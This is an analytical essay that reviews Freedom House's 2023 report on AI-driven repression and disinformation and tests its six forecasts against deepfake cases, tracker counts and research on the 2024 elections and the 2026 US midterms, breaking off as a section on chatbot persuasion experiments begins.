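# Freedom House's 2023 report on AI, repression and disinformation, and how its warnings turned out

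## What the report found and predicted in October 2023

Freedom House is a US nonprofit, founded in 1941, that grades countries on political rights and civil liberties. Its annual survey, *Freedom on the Net*, grades them on internet freedom, based on how easily people can get online, what they can read there, and what happens to them for what they post. The 13th edition, published on 4 October 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, focused on AI. In its main essay, *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence*, Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson (2023) argued that AI was making covert propaganda and online censorship cheaper and harder to spot. They reported that people had already used generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, to distort political or social information in at least 16 countries, and they expected this to become much more common.

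A warning like this can come true in part. Hardly anyone may see a fake, or it may reach millions of people without changing a mind or a vote. Nearly all the evidence in the essay is about the use of fakes, with little on how many people saw them and almost nothing on whether they influenced anyone.

### How the survey works

The 2023 edition covered 70 countries, home to 88 percent of the world's internet users, from June 2022 to May 2023. More than 85 analysts and advisers contributed. According to the PDF edition, Freedom House's *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a researcher or organisation answers 21 questions for each country, split into nearly 100 subquestions. A country can earn up to 25 points for access, 35 for the absence of limits on content and 40 for respect for users' rights, so scores run from 0 (least free) to 100 (most free). The researchers debate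 the draft scores at regional meetings, and Freedom House staff then fact-check the country reports and review the scores for consistency.

Freedom House staff collected the figures about AI for the essay, separately from the country scores. They covered the same 70 countries and drew on the country reports, their own research and outside trackers such as the AI Incident Database and Graphika, a firm that investigates online networks. One of the 21 indicators deals with manipulated information. Its subquestions cover whether officials covertly use people or "automated systems" to push favoured stories, and whether coordinated disinformation has a significant impact on public debate. Its average had fallen more over the previous decade than that of any other indicator. But it carries at most 4 of the 100 points and does not single out generative AI, so readers can infer almost nothing from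 a country's score about how much AI propaganda circulated there.

Freedom House's *Acknowledgements* (2023) lists ten funders for the edition, including Google, Amazon, Verizon, the Dutch foreign ministry and the US State Department's human rights bureau. Freedom House stated that donors do not influence its findings. The essay gives that claim some support, because in it Freedom House criticised Google and Twitch, Amazon's streaming service, by name for cutting safety staff and faulted American politicians for trying to ban TikTok.

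### Sixteen countries and forty-seven

Funk and colleagues counted a country if someone there had used tools that generate images, text or audio "to distort information on political or social issues". They set no minimum amount. Funk told Hendrix (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool of Repression*, about "16 different examples", which suggests that one good example was enough. The user did not have to be a government. Those behind the published cases include an ousted prime minister, staff of two American presidential campaigns, Venezuelan state media and several unidentified makers.

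The other headline figure, 47, is the number of countries where progovernment commentators were at work, a total that had doubled in ten years. These commentators, who may be officials, hired contractors or party loyalists, covertly post in a government's favour. A country could be among the 47 without any use of AI and among the 16 without any government involvement, so the figures don't show that 16 of the 47 governments had taken up AI. An infographic in the PDF edition makes them easy to misread this way, because it shows the two numbers next to each other under a title about using AI to augment disinformation campaigns. Two of its AI examples, a fake Brazilian news report and a fake image of French police violence, are not linked to any government. The clearest overlap is Kyrgyzstan, where political parties hired bloggers and high school students to post propaganda, and one group reportedly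 paid $350,000 for an AI-generated bot network that created 150 fake profiles a day.

Freedom House wrote in its key findings that generative AI threatened to "supercharge" disinformation campaigns. In the infographic's caption, it wrote more cautiously that the technology was "slowly beginning to enhance" them.

The report said its count of 16 was probably too low. Fact-checkers struggle to tell whether an item was made with AI, partly because many AI companies do not require labels on what their tools produce, and even a confirmed fake is hard to trace to its maker. That argument is fair, but the same difficulty can produce false positives, when somebody blames AI for a fake that a person edited by hand or for a genuine recording. The report also said the true number might still be small in 2023 because governments and their contractors take time to adopt new tools, and the early tools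 worked best in English.

The essay and its graphics name only some of the 16 countries. Freedom House released the country data in a separate spreadsheet, which few readers of a news story would open. Gizmodo's *Generative AI Is the Newest Tool in the Dictator's Handbook* misstated the count, reporting that political leaders in at least 16 countries had deployed deepfakes. A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered, usually with AI, to show convincingly something that did not happen. Freedom House's count was broader and could include machine-written text and material made by anonymous pranksters.

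### The cases

The Nigerian case looks the most like what people feared. During the February 2023 elections, an audio clip spread on social media in which an opposition presidential candidate seemed to discuss plans to rig the vote. Funk and colleagues stated without qualification that AI had manipulated the clip, but they did not say who made it or describe any test of the audio. They wrote only that the clip "threatened to inflame" partisan hostility and old doubts about Nigerian elections, and did not estimate how many people heard or believed it.

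In May 2023 Imran Khan, the former Pakistani prime minister then feuding with the military, shared a clip in which a woman boldly faces riot police. No one disputes that he posted it. The essay calls the clip an AI-generated video, but according to Gizmodo it showed Khan's supporters and ended on an AI-generated still image. Khan was himself a target of state repression then, so the case fits awkwardly in an essay about AI as an instrument of repression. It does fit the essay's count, which includes any case in which someone used AI to distort information.

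In the United States, accounts affiliated with the campaigns of Donald Trump and Ron DeSantis, rivals for the Republican nomination, used AI-generated material to attack the opposing candidate. A video against Trump mixed three fabricated images of him embracing Anthony Fauci, a health official whom many Republican voters disliked, with three genuine photographs of the two men. The intent to mislead is plain, since the real pictures made the fake ones more believable. Trump's side mocked DeSantis's campaign launch with fake audio of George Soros, Adolf Hitler and the Devil, which it seems unlikely anyone took for a real recording. A manipulated video of President Biden making transphobic remarks also "spread rapidly" in February 2023, but Freedom House could only presume its purpose.

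State involvement is best documented in Venezuela. Early in 2023, state media shared videos in which presenters of a nonexistent international news channel praised the country's economy. The presenters were avatars made with a commercial tool from the British company Synthesia, which said this use broke its terms of service. Graphika linked Synthesia's product to "Wolf News", an invented station that aimed messages favourable to the Chinese Communist Party at American audiences. The essay reports that the Wolf News videos were poor and few people saw them.

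In the first version of the essay, Freedom House wrote that Synthesia had produced the Venezuelan videos, and a photo caption credited the company with creating the propaganda channel, House of News Español. Freedom House corrected the web version on 21 November 2023 to explain that Synthesia's clients had made the broadcast with its tool. The PDF edition still has the original wording.

In the last major case, a politician claimed that recordings of him were fake. In April 2023, leaked clips captured Palanivel Thiagarajan, a senior official of the ruling party in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, disparaging his colleagues. He said the clips were machine-generated. Independent researchers concluded that at least one was authentic, which leaves open whether the others were (Gizmodo shortened this to "It was real"). Thiagarajan was seeking what scholars call the liar's dividend, the ability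 to dismiss genuine evidence as fake once people know that convincing fakes are common. The case is good evidence that politicians had learned to try this, but the essay does not cover whether voters or party colleagues believed him.

In a murkier case from Ethiopia, state-affiliated media released audio that supposedly linked a militia to the killing of a ruling-party member. One organisation said the audio had been manipulated with AI, and a fact-checking group then accused that organisation of being fake. The essay does not resolve the dispute.

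Funk and colleagues noted that the great majority of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes target women, often to drive them out of public life. Their examples were the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub, whom attackers targeted as early as 2018, and the American disinformation expert Nina Jankowicz. Such a video can harm its victim even when viewers know it is fake, so a test that measures only votes and opinions would miss this damage.

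### Six forecasts

The predictions are scattered through the essay, and some are firmer than others. Put in order, with what it would take to check them, they come to six:

1. Progovernment commentators and the companies around them "will undoubtedly increase their reliance on AI-based tools". This is a claim about use, and investigators can check it whenever they expose a network.
2. The impact of AI-generated disinformation "will deepen" as the quality and quantity of the output outrun the people trying to detect, debunk or remove it. Testing this takes evidence on reach and belief, and the authors supplied no baseline for either.
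3. The dangers "will skyrocket" as malicious actors find more ways round chatbots' safeguards, exploit open-source models (which anyone can download and alter) and turn to rival products with weaker protections. Each of those conditions is easy to observe, but "dangers" could mean attempts or it could mean damage.
4. Fakes are "exacerbating the challenge of the so-called liar's dividend". The verb is in the present tense, so this becomes a forecast only in combination with the expectation that fakes will multiply.
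5. As chatbots spread, "a growing number of governments" will try to ensure that they "reinforce rather than challenge existing information controls". Counting governments would settle it.
6. Generative AI will build on older methods of manipulation but "may never replace them entirely", and blunt censorship, such as blocked websites and internet shutdowns, will continue.

None of the six forecasts has a date. Freedom House's *Advances In AI are Compounding Internet Freedom's Decline* (2023), a commentary published the next day, referred to escalation "in the coming years", and Funk told Hendrix that she expected things to get "a lot worse" over the same unspecified period. She told Time (2023) that AI was increasing the scale of digital repression without having replaced its traditional forms, and that she expected this to get worse as AI grew more sophisticated. The lack of deadlines makes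 the forecasts hard to prove wrong, but the first, fifth and sixth are specific enough to be tested.

The reasoning behind the first three starts with cheap consumer tools, which let people with a financial or political motive make false material without skill or staff. Somebody still had to spread that material, and the report pointed to networks of commentators that already existed in the 47 countries and to the commercial market that had grown up around them. Before Nigeria's election, influencers took money to spread false stories tying candidates to militant or separatist groups, in one case reportedly as much as $45,000. An Israeli outfit known as Team Jorge reportedly sold a platform that wrote text from keywords and posted it through fake accounts. Funk told Hendrix that AI makes disinformation easier to create and that the existing networks then spread it at scale.

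Funk and colleagues also argued that technology companies had weakened their defences. After Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X) in October 2022, the company dismissed specialists in trust and safety, human rights and particular regions, and began charging for the data feed that researchers relied on. Meta, Google, Microsoft, Snap and Twitch also cut teams working on elections, AI ethics or content moderation. Funk and colleagues suspected that the companies were relying on AI to replace the lost expertise, even in dealing with problems that AI had caused.

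The fifth forecast was based on the early years of social media, when the most technically capable authoritarian states moved first to control it and others followed. By mid-2023 China had already begun to regulate what chatbots could say, and at least 22 countries required or pushed platforms to use automated moderation, so the authors expected the pattern to repeat.

For the sixth, the report's best evidence was the Turkish election of May 2023. Someone had spliced clips together so that an outlawed Kurdish militant group appeared to endorse Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's opponent, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu. Erdoğan promoted the video as substantially true while seeming to concede that somebody might have doctored it. Of all the fakes in the essay, this one had the most powerful sponsor, and making it required only ordinary editing, not generative AI.

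### The 2024 elections and the "perfect storm"

The essay contains surprisingly little about 2024, given how people remember it. One passage mentions the consequential elections due in the coming year, then discusses governments suppressing speech, with Mexico as the example. Another warns that censorship was making India's upcoming election less fair. Only one sentence connects elections with AI. In it, Funk and colleagues wrote that the stakes of the platforms' staff cuts were high because important countries would vote in 2024 and AI-generated material was becoming more common. The essay does not predict that AI would decide an election, or even be the main threat to one. When Funk and Vesteinsson discussed India's election with Hendrix, their main concern was politicians pressing platforms to delete criticism.

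Context's *AI supercharges disinformation and censorship, report warns* linked the findings to the at least 65 national elections due in 2024 and quoted an Indian fact-checker, Karen Rebelo, who called AI a "military-grade weapon in the hands of bad actors". Six days after the launch, Axios' *Democracies at a tipping point* (2023) listed cheap generative tools, a lack of legal guardrails, looser moderation and layoffs as the makings of a "perfect misinformation storm". In the same article, Senator Mark Warner said that Russia's interference in the 2016 US election was "child's play" compared with what AI could now do.

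A year later, in Freedom House's *The Struggle for Trust Online*, Funk, Vesteinsson and Baker (2024) recalled that "Freedom House and other commentators" had warned of a perfect storm that could prove disastrous for information integrity in 2024, then played down AI's effect so far. They cited no document for the warning. The phrase "perfect storm" does not appear in the October 2023 essay, the next day's commentary or the press release, Freedom House's *Advances in Artificial Intelligence Are Amplifying a Crisis for Human Rights Online* (2023). The essay describes all the contributing factors, above all easy-to-use tools and gutted safety teams, but does not warn of disaster in a particular year. It seems fairer to hold Freedom House to the six forecasts and to treat the perfect storm as a common fear that autumn, which its staff evidently shared.

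Some people who were alarmed about 2024 put other concerns ahead of AI. In *Seismic Shifts*, a Center for Democracy & Technology study, Jackson, Adler and colleagues (2023) expected the American election to be the country's most vulnerable to political disinformation in eight years. They pointed to online trust and safety outcomes that were often as bad as in 2016 or worse, while independent groups that countered election falsehoods were rethinking their whole approach.

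### The case against alarm

The security expert Bruce Schneier thought AI was uniquely suited to internet propaganda, but he wrote in Fortune (2023), days before the Freedom House launch, that nobody yet knew how effective it would be. That October, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier went further, arguing in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review that demand and distribution limit misinformation more than supply does.

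If that is right, much of the reasoning about cost is weaker. The Turkish video shows that a fake could be made cheaply without generative AI, and a tool that makes fakes even cheaper only adds to material that most people were not reading anyway. Attention is still scarce, and so is an audience that wants the story. Wolf News fits this view well. Its makers could produce as many presenters as they liked, but this made no difference because nobody was watching.

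Freedom House had a partial answer, since it never claimed that supply alone was enough. It expected AI to provide material for networks that already had followers, influencers and state broadcasters behind them. The disagreement is therefore about what limited those networks. If they were short of material, or of staff who could write well in a foreign language, generative AI should have helped them considerably. If they were already posting about as much as their audiences would take, it would mainly have saved them money. In that case, the first forecast could come true in full, with every propaganda operation in the world using AI, while the second failed.

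## AI in the elections of 2024

Slovakia voted on 30 September 2023, four days before Freedom House published its report and four months after the period it covered had ended. The campaign produced the first election deepfake to get worldwide attention. Over the next fifteen months, countries with close to half the world's population held elections, so researchers had many chances to test the report's forecast that AI-generated disinformation would have a deepening impact. They found it much easier to document how AI was used than to show what effect it had.

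### From Slovakia to Romania

Two days before the Slovak vote, a fake audio clip appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the main pro-European party, seemed to discuss rigging the election with the journalist Monika Tódová. Both quickly denied it, but Slovak law bans media discussion of an election in its last 48 hours. According to the Coalition For Women In Journalism's *Deepfake Audio Clip Aims to Manipulate Voters and Discredit Journalist Monika Tódová*, Meta did not answer a request to remove the clip from Facebook, and its rules on manipulated media covered only video. Investigators found the clip in 20 posts on Facebook pages, but it spread mostly through personal profiles, which are hard to track, and its maker remained unknown. Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, put the audience in the tens of thousands.

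Šimečka lost to Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine. Some commentators called this the first election swung by a deepfake, because exit polls had put Šimečka ahead. But people answer exit polls after voting, so a clip that changed their votes would have changed the exit polls too. In *Beyond the deepfake hype*, De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) offered a more ordinary explanation, that many distrustful Fico supporters would not talk to pollsters. Fico's party also finished nearly 150,000 votes ahead of Šimečka's. The clip's audience was in the tens of thousands, and nearly all of them would have had to switch sides to produce that gap.

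The audience may have been larger, since the clip also spread by chain email and on pro-Fico Telegram channels, and several prominent politicians shared it. De Nadal and Jančárik did not dismiss the clip, pointing out that only 18 percent of Slovaks trusted their government and over half already believed stories about election manipulation, so it matched what many listeners expected to hear. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, written in early 2024, argues that the clip played a key role by galvanising disenchanted voters, but calls its own analysis speculative.

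In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received a robocall that used a clone of President Biden's voice to ask them not to vote in the state's primary. According to PolitiFact, a street magician from New Orleans made the audio in 20 minutes for $1. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant who had hired him $6 million. The consultant also faced 13 felony charges, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan noted in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that the call was a fixed recording, which a human impersonator could have made about as easily. It would also have worked only on people who believed that the president was calling them himself. It is unclear whether the call kept anyone from voting.

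Imran Khan was in prison when Pakistan voted in February 2024, and the authorities had barred him from running. His party held virtual rallies at which an AI avatar of Khan delivered speeches he had written in prison. Funk, Vesteinsson and Baker reported that users had trouble getting online during the rallies, and that candidates linked to the party did well even though they had to run as independents. Nobody knows how much the avatar contributed to that result, since Khan was popular without it. The avatar involved little deception, since the party was using AI to get around censorship.

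Indian campaigns used AI on a much larger scale, cloning candidates, celebrities and dead politicians, and translating speeches for a country with more than 22 languages. The best evidence on deception there comes from Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard's study of two million WhatsApp messages, cited in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025). Of 1,858 viral messages, fewer than two dozen, about one percent, contained AI-generated content. In one misleading video, somebody had simply cut out the word "not" so that the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi appeared to predict victory for his opponent, Narendra Modi.

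Indonesia's election is harder to classify. Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of past human rights abuses, softened his image with likeable AI-generated cartoons of himself during his successful presidential campaign. The cartoons made no claim that a fact-checker could rate false, so this kind of campaigning hardly shows up in statistics on misinformation. Kapoor and Narayanan regard it as an old kind of propaganda and think the cartoons would have cost very little to make without AI.

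The case closest to Freedom House's forecast comes from Rwanda. Before the July 2024 election, a network of accounts spread AI-generated messages and images in support of the president, Paul Kagame. Funk, Vesteinsson and Baker mention the network in one sentence, without giving the number of accounts or the size of their audience. Kagame officially won about 99 percent of the vote, so the network can't have changed who won. Its purpose, if it had one, was probably to make support look spontaneous or to drown out critics.

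Romania's election had the most dramatic outcome of the period but the weakest connection to generative AI. Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate, won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024. The Constitutional Court annulled the vote on 6 December, after the president had declassified intelligence documents alleging a covert TikTok campaign for Georgescu. The allegations concerned coordinated accounts, influencers who didn't disclose that they were paid, and undeclared spending, none of which requires generative AI. The court's ruling mentioned the opaque use of "artificial intelligence" in general terms, but didn't identify a fabricated recording or image that had misled voters. A platform's recommendation system is also AI in the broad sense, and people who cite Romania as a deepfake election are confusing it with generative AI.

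### What the trackers counted

The largest count is from the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland. IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) lists 215 incidents across the 50 countries that held competitive national elections that year, and four-fifths of those countries had at least one. Candidates and parties were behind 25 percent of the incidents and foreign actors behind 20 percent, while 46 percent had no known source.

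IPIE's researchers set out to include every reported political use, and the Oman Observer's *AI is starting to wear down democracy* mentions translated speeches among them. But CIVICUS, a civil society alliance, described all 215 incidents as deepfake disinformation in *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*. The panel classed 69 percent of the incidents as harmful, though IPIE (2025) explained in its press release that this was how they were "portrayed", in a database built largely from media reports. Journalists are more likely to write about a smear than about a translated leaflet, so the true share of harmful uses was probably lower.

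Kapoor and Narayanan sorted a smaller list, the 78 cases collected by the magazine WIRED, by intent. They found no intent to deceive in 39, including parodies, open campaign uses and chatbots that gave wrong answers to honest questions. They had first written that most uses were not deceptive, then corrected this to half. If four financial scams that used politicians' faces are excluded, 39 of the remaining 74 cases were not deceptive. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated what the same thing would have cost without AI, and the estimate was never more than a few hundred dollars. One video that WIRED had listed as AI-generated actually featured a hired actor.

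In May 2024, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections held since January 2023 or due in 2024 (King's College London, 2024). Some of the 112 had not yet taken place, so these figures don't give a rate of interference. The researchers confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British election in July, according to IET (2024), and found 11 in the European Parliament and French elections together. In their November report, quoted by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2024), they wrote that the American campaign had "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate – volumes".

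The counts depend heavily on where researchers look. The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) reviewed 482 news articles on France alone and found 14 AI cases in the first half of 2024, more than the Turing researchers had found for France and the whole European election.

Meta's figure is the one people quote most loosely. Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, wrote in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (2024) that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of "all fact-checked misinformation" around that year's major elections. The numerator is limited to those topics, but the denominator includes misinformation on any subject. If fact-checkers spent much of their time on health scares or celebrity hoaxes, AI's share of *election* misinformation was higher than the reported figure, by an amount Meta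 did not disclose. The figure is also based on the number of fact-checkers' ratings, not on views.

Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure, but fact-checkers elsewhere also found low figures, several of which Simon and Altay collected. AI accounted for 1.35 percent of the 1,695 fact-checks by Logically Facts, 1.9 percent of fact-checked content in one estimate for Bangladesh, and about 6 percent of the examples of American election misinformation that the News Literacy Project gathered.

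None of these results can be compared with Freedom House's 16 countries to show a trend. The difference between 16 in 2023 and IPIE's 40 in 2024 (four-fifths of its 50) does not measure a rise, because the two organizations chose countries and defined AI use differently. Freedom House looked at 70 countries, many of which had no national election in its twelve months, and counted only uses that distorted information. IPIE looked only at countries with competitive elections and counted benign uses as well. Khan's avatar speeches would fit IPIE's definition but probably not Freedom House's. The other results are not counts of countries. Kapoor and Narayanan counted cases, the Turing researchers mostly counted items that had gone viral, and Meta reported a percentage. Reporters were also looking for deepfakes in 2024 in a way that few had been in 2022, which would have raised any count based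 on news coverage even if use had stayed flat.

### Freedom House's reassessment

In October 2024, Funk, Vesteinsson and Baker wrote for Freedom House that generative AI "was frequently used to create false and misleading content", but that AI-assisted disinformation campaigns had had "a minimal impact on electoral outcomes", based on the available evidence from civil society, academics and the media. They did not update the figure of 16 in that passage or give another number to support "frequently". They cited OpenAI's announcement in May that it had disrupted operations linked to China, Iran, Israel and Russia, which had used ChatGPT within more conventional campaigns and reached few people.

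This was a change of tone from "supercharge", though not quite a retraction. Freedom House repeated its 2023 point about slow adoption and warned of a major research gap in detecting covert campaigns and their use of AI.

The verdict also came early, since the edition covered June 2023 to May 2024 and appeared before Americans voted in November. It mentioned a few later events, such as the Rwandan election, but the British, French and European Parliament votes all fell after the coverage period. Later evidence mostly supported the verdict. In January 2025 Samuel Stockwell, a researcher at the Turing Institute, told a British parliamentary committee that the institute had found "no conclusive evidence" of a meaningful effect on results across 2024. *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)* gave two reasons. There was little AI material compared with false statements by politicians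 and influencers, and the people who consumed deepfakes often agreed with them already.

### Harm that the counts may miss

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who were among the sceptics of October 2023, concluded that 2024 had proved them right. In their view, politicians' willingness to lie and break norms, party loyalty and voters' circumstances all mattered far more than AI. They argued that if AI had swayed voters en masse, even poor data would show traces of it, such as results far from the polls or odd patterns in turnout. This argument is convincing for large effects but much less so for a close race, where a shift of half a point can decide the winner and still fall within ordinary polling error. Simon and Altay accept that the evidence does not rule out subtler influence. They also limited their argument to broadly democratic countries, which leaves out Rwanda and many of the governments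 that worry Freedom House most.

Investigators surely miss most uses of AI. Fact-checkers already had trouble spotting AI material in 2023, and De Nadal and Jančárik stress that encrypted apps hide how far a message travels. But a fake needs a big audience to move a national vote, and a fake with a big audience usually attracts a denial from the person it smears, as happened in Slovakia within hours or days. A mass of plausible AI-written posts, each with few readers, could escape notice. Investigators might find the false story without learning that a machine wrote it, in which case they would undercount AI's role but not the story's reach. The Indian WhatsApp study examined private messages and still found little AI content, although it too could count only what researchers recognised.

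Platforms also made evidence harder to find by restricting access to their data. X banned nearly all automated data collection in September 2023, and in August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following posts across Facebook and Instagram in real time. Funk, Vesteinsson and Baker describe its replacement as far more limited. American researchers who had tracked election rumours in 2020 faced lawsuits and congressional subpoenas, and some cut back their work. As a result, outsiders could not check Meta's percentage. These limits are a good reason to have less confidence in the "minimal impact" conclusion, especially for the US, which voted after CrowdTangle closed, but they are not evidence that AI had an effect.

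The objection about women is stronger because it rests on harms that can be observed. During the British campaign, people made pornographic deepfakes of female politicians, some of whom said they felt distressed and "sick". Stockwell warned that more such cases could discourage women from standing. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, found that AI-driven abuse in the 2024 elections in Brazil and Mexico fell disproportionately on female and LGBTQIA+ candidates. Simon and Altay also list the harassment of women among the harms that are neglected when people fixate on swayed votes. The harm to the targets is well documented, but the idea that it has kept anyone from running is still conjecture, and it is hard to test because people who never stood leave no record.

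The evidence on public trust is patchy. Stockwell reported that some British users could not tell whether election material was authentic. Simon and Altay cite a small German experiment in which people who saw a deepfake rated all kinds of media as less credible, even after learning that what they saw was fake, but the study did not follow them over time. Alarm about AI may itself cause some of the harm. A candidate for the party Reform UK received online abuse after people decided he did not exist because his profile picture looked edited, even though no deepfake had deceived anybody. A US survey found that four in five people were worried about AI's role in election misinformation. Those who followed more news about AI worried more, though that could be because worried people read more of it.

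### Did the warnings prevent the harm?

A warning that leads people to take precautions can look wrong because it worked. Funk, Vesteinsson and Baker wrote that the warning signs had been a "catalyst" for new efforts by governments, companies and civil society groups, but that it was too early to say how well these worked. A commentary in The Japan Times (2025) suggested that users had become more discerning and that fact-checkers and platforms had done a better job, but said the reason for AI's small effect was "not entirely clear". Even Simon and Altay grant that exaggerated concern may have helped.

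Dozens of technology companies signed the AI Elections Accord in February 2024, pledging to help prevent deceptive AI content from interfering with that year's votes. In India, Meta and a coalition of fact-checkers opened a WhatsApp tipline for suspected deepfakes. Clegg reported that Meta's image generator had refused 590,000 requests for pictures of Biden, Trump, Harris and their running mates in the month before the American election. That figure shows very little about how much harm was averted, because nobody knows how many of the requests were jokes, how many were repeat attempts by the same people, or how many users went to another generator. A determined deceiver refused by every AI company could also have hired an editor for a few hundred dollars, according to Kapoor and Narayanan's estimates.

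Better evidence comes from people who made the material. *Generative Propaganda (2025)* reports that influencers, political consultants and other creators tended to make their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone instead of attacking a rival, in order to limit the legal and reputational consequences. They were therefore deterred in some way, but fear of a lawsuit or public embarrassment long predates the warnings of 2023 and would do little to restrain an anonymous or foreign operator.

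The Turing researchers found more viral AI disinformation in the American campaign than in Europe, where the European Commission had issued election guidelines telling large platforms to label AI-generated content. The guidelines may explain the difference, but so may the fact that the American campaign was longer and far more expensive and took place in a bitterly divided country. No study has separated the two explanations. According to Clegg, fictitious videos about the American election that US intelligence linked to Russia appeared on X and Telegram, not on Meta's apps, which suggests that stricter rules on one platform had partly moved the material to another.

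## Campaigns, influence operations and persuasion after 2024

Freedom House had set no deadline for its forecasts, so the modest effects of 2024 could not refute them. Over the next two years, AI advertising grew from a novelty into a nine-figure expense for American campaigns, and researchers tested in very large experiments whether chatbots can change people's political views.

### The American midterms of 2026

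Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 midterms, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, and Republican-affiliated groups placed 90 percent of the ads. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) takes these figures from the journalism institute Poynter and does not explain how they were counted. They imply a 2024 total of at most about $62,000, which is consistent with the figure of under $50,000 from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, so both may rest on the same data.

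Wesleyan explains in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) that its staff find AI ads by following news reports about them, searching for ads that carry an AI disclaimer and watching for AI visuals themselves. They then look up the tracking firm AdImpact's estimate of what each ad cost to run. In May they had found 33 ads costing about $20 million, and by early September 164 ads costing just under $80 million. By 11 October the count was 220 videos and more than $137 million, according to Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

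These sums are mostly the price of airtime and online placement. The total includes an ad's whole budget even if AI supplied only a stock shot of a handshake, so it is a poor measure of how much fabricated material voters saw. Wesleyan's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* put all political ad spending through 9 August at almost $3 billion, and spending on the AI ads Wesleyan knew of four weeks later was less than 3 percent of that.

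The true share was certainly higher. Michael Franz, one of Wesleyan's directors, explained in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that his team catches obvious deepfakes, such as one from Maine in which Barack Obama pats a Republican clutching cash on the back, but misses subtler uses. The team would have missed those in 2024 too, so the rise is real, but the multiple of 3,000 is unreliable.

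More than 70 percent of the 220 videos did not disclose their use of AI. No federal law required them to, and Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, blamed a patchwork of state laws. The real proportion without disclosure was probably higher, because Wesleyan finds the ads partly by searching for disclaimers.

An unlabelled ad is not necessarily deceptive. In January Ken Paxton, a Republican running for the Senate in Texas, shared a video of his primary opponent, John Cornyn, dancing with a Democratic congresswoman. He posted it under his own name, with a caption quoted by The Texas Tribune (2026) that made the mockery obvious. His later ad against the Democratic nominee, James Talarico, is harder to excuse. It showed an AI-generated Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon, which few people would take literally, but also delivering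 an invented monologue on God and gender. Talarico often talks about his faith, so viewers could easily believe he had said something similar. A group called Citizens for Sanity posted six AI-generated ads about him over several days. In one, described by PolitiFact, a lifelike Talarico calls Jesus "a radical feminist". Unlike covert propaganda, all of these ads had a visible sponsor, but such ads can still mislead voters about what an opponent has said.

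The sceptics of 2023 had argued that distribution limits misinformation more than supply does. These campaigns bought distribution, so their AI material reached voters, but an ordinary attack ad with the same budget would have reached just as many. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that political advertising typically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point, and the spending totals contain no evidence that AI versions do better. Ten days before the vote, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) described the AI ads' electoral and social impact as still to be seen. Travis Ridout, another Wesleyan director, told Rogelberg he worried that voters would decide to believe nothing at all, a harm that counting ads would not measure.

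### Covert fakes and state-linked networks

Two European elections in October 2025 produced clearer attempts to deceive. Days before Ireland's presidential vote, a fake news bulletin in the style of the national broadcaster, RTÉ, showed the front-runner, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. She denounced it, Meta took it down, and she won with about 63 percent of the vote. In the Netherlands, journalists discovered that two members of parliament from Geert Wilders's party were behind an anonymous Facebook page that posted AI-generated images of the left-wing leader Frans Timmermans. Wilders apologised. The Irish fake was timed like the Slovak one of 2023, but Connolly's margin shows it did not decide the election. The Dutch case was closer to what Freedom House had feared from people in power, because elected politicians hid their authorship.

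Governments' supporters also used more AI. After a terrorist attack in Kashmir in April 2025, influencers and commenters linked to the Indian and Pakistani governments posted waves of inflammatory AI-generated content. Vesteinsson and Baker (2025), in *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet*, Freedom House's survey for that year, wrote that this drowned out reliable news. They gave no figures for the number of posts or the size of the audience, and people would have posted rumours and old footage during a crisis between two nuclear powers even without AI. OpenAI disclosed a network of automated accounts that used ChatGPT to write messages supporting Ghana's governing New Patriotic Party before the December 2024 election, which the party lost.

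The best evidence on how AI changes a propagandist's work comes from DCWeekly, a site with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. In autumn 2023 its operators began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles taken from elsewhere. Morgan Wack and colleagues, writing in PNAS Nexus in 2025, found that the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects after the change. In their survey experiment, in which Americans read articles from both periods, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

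So the operators produced more without losing quality, as Freedom House's argument about cost would predict. But a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out that they also gained money or staff at about the same time. The experiment also did not test how many readers DCWeekly could find for its extra articles, because researchers showed the articles to the people surveyed. OpenAI's investigators saw little sign that AI solved the problem of finding readers. Ben Nimmo, who led the company's work on influence operations, told NPR in June 2025 that better tools did not necessarily mean better outcomes for the networks OpenAI had caught.

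### What the persuasion experiments measured

All of this material was one-way, whether an ad, a post or an article. In December 2025, Science and Nature published experiments on chatbots that respond to people's arguments.

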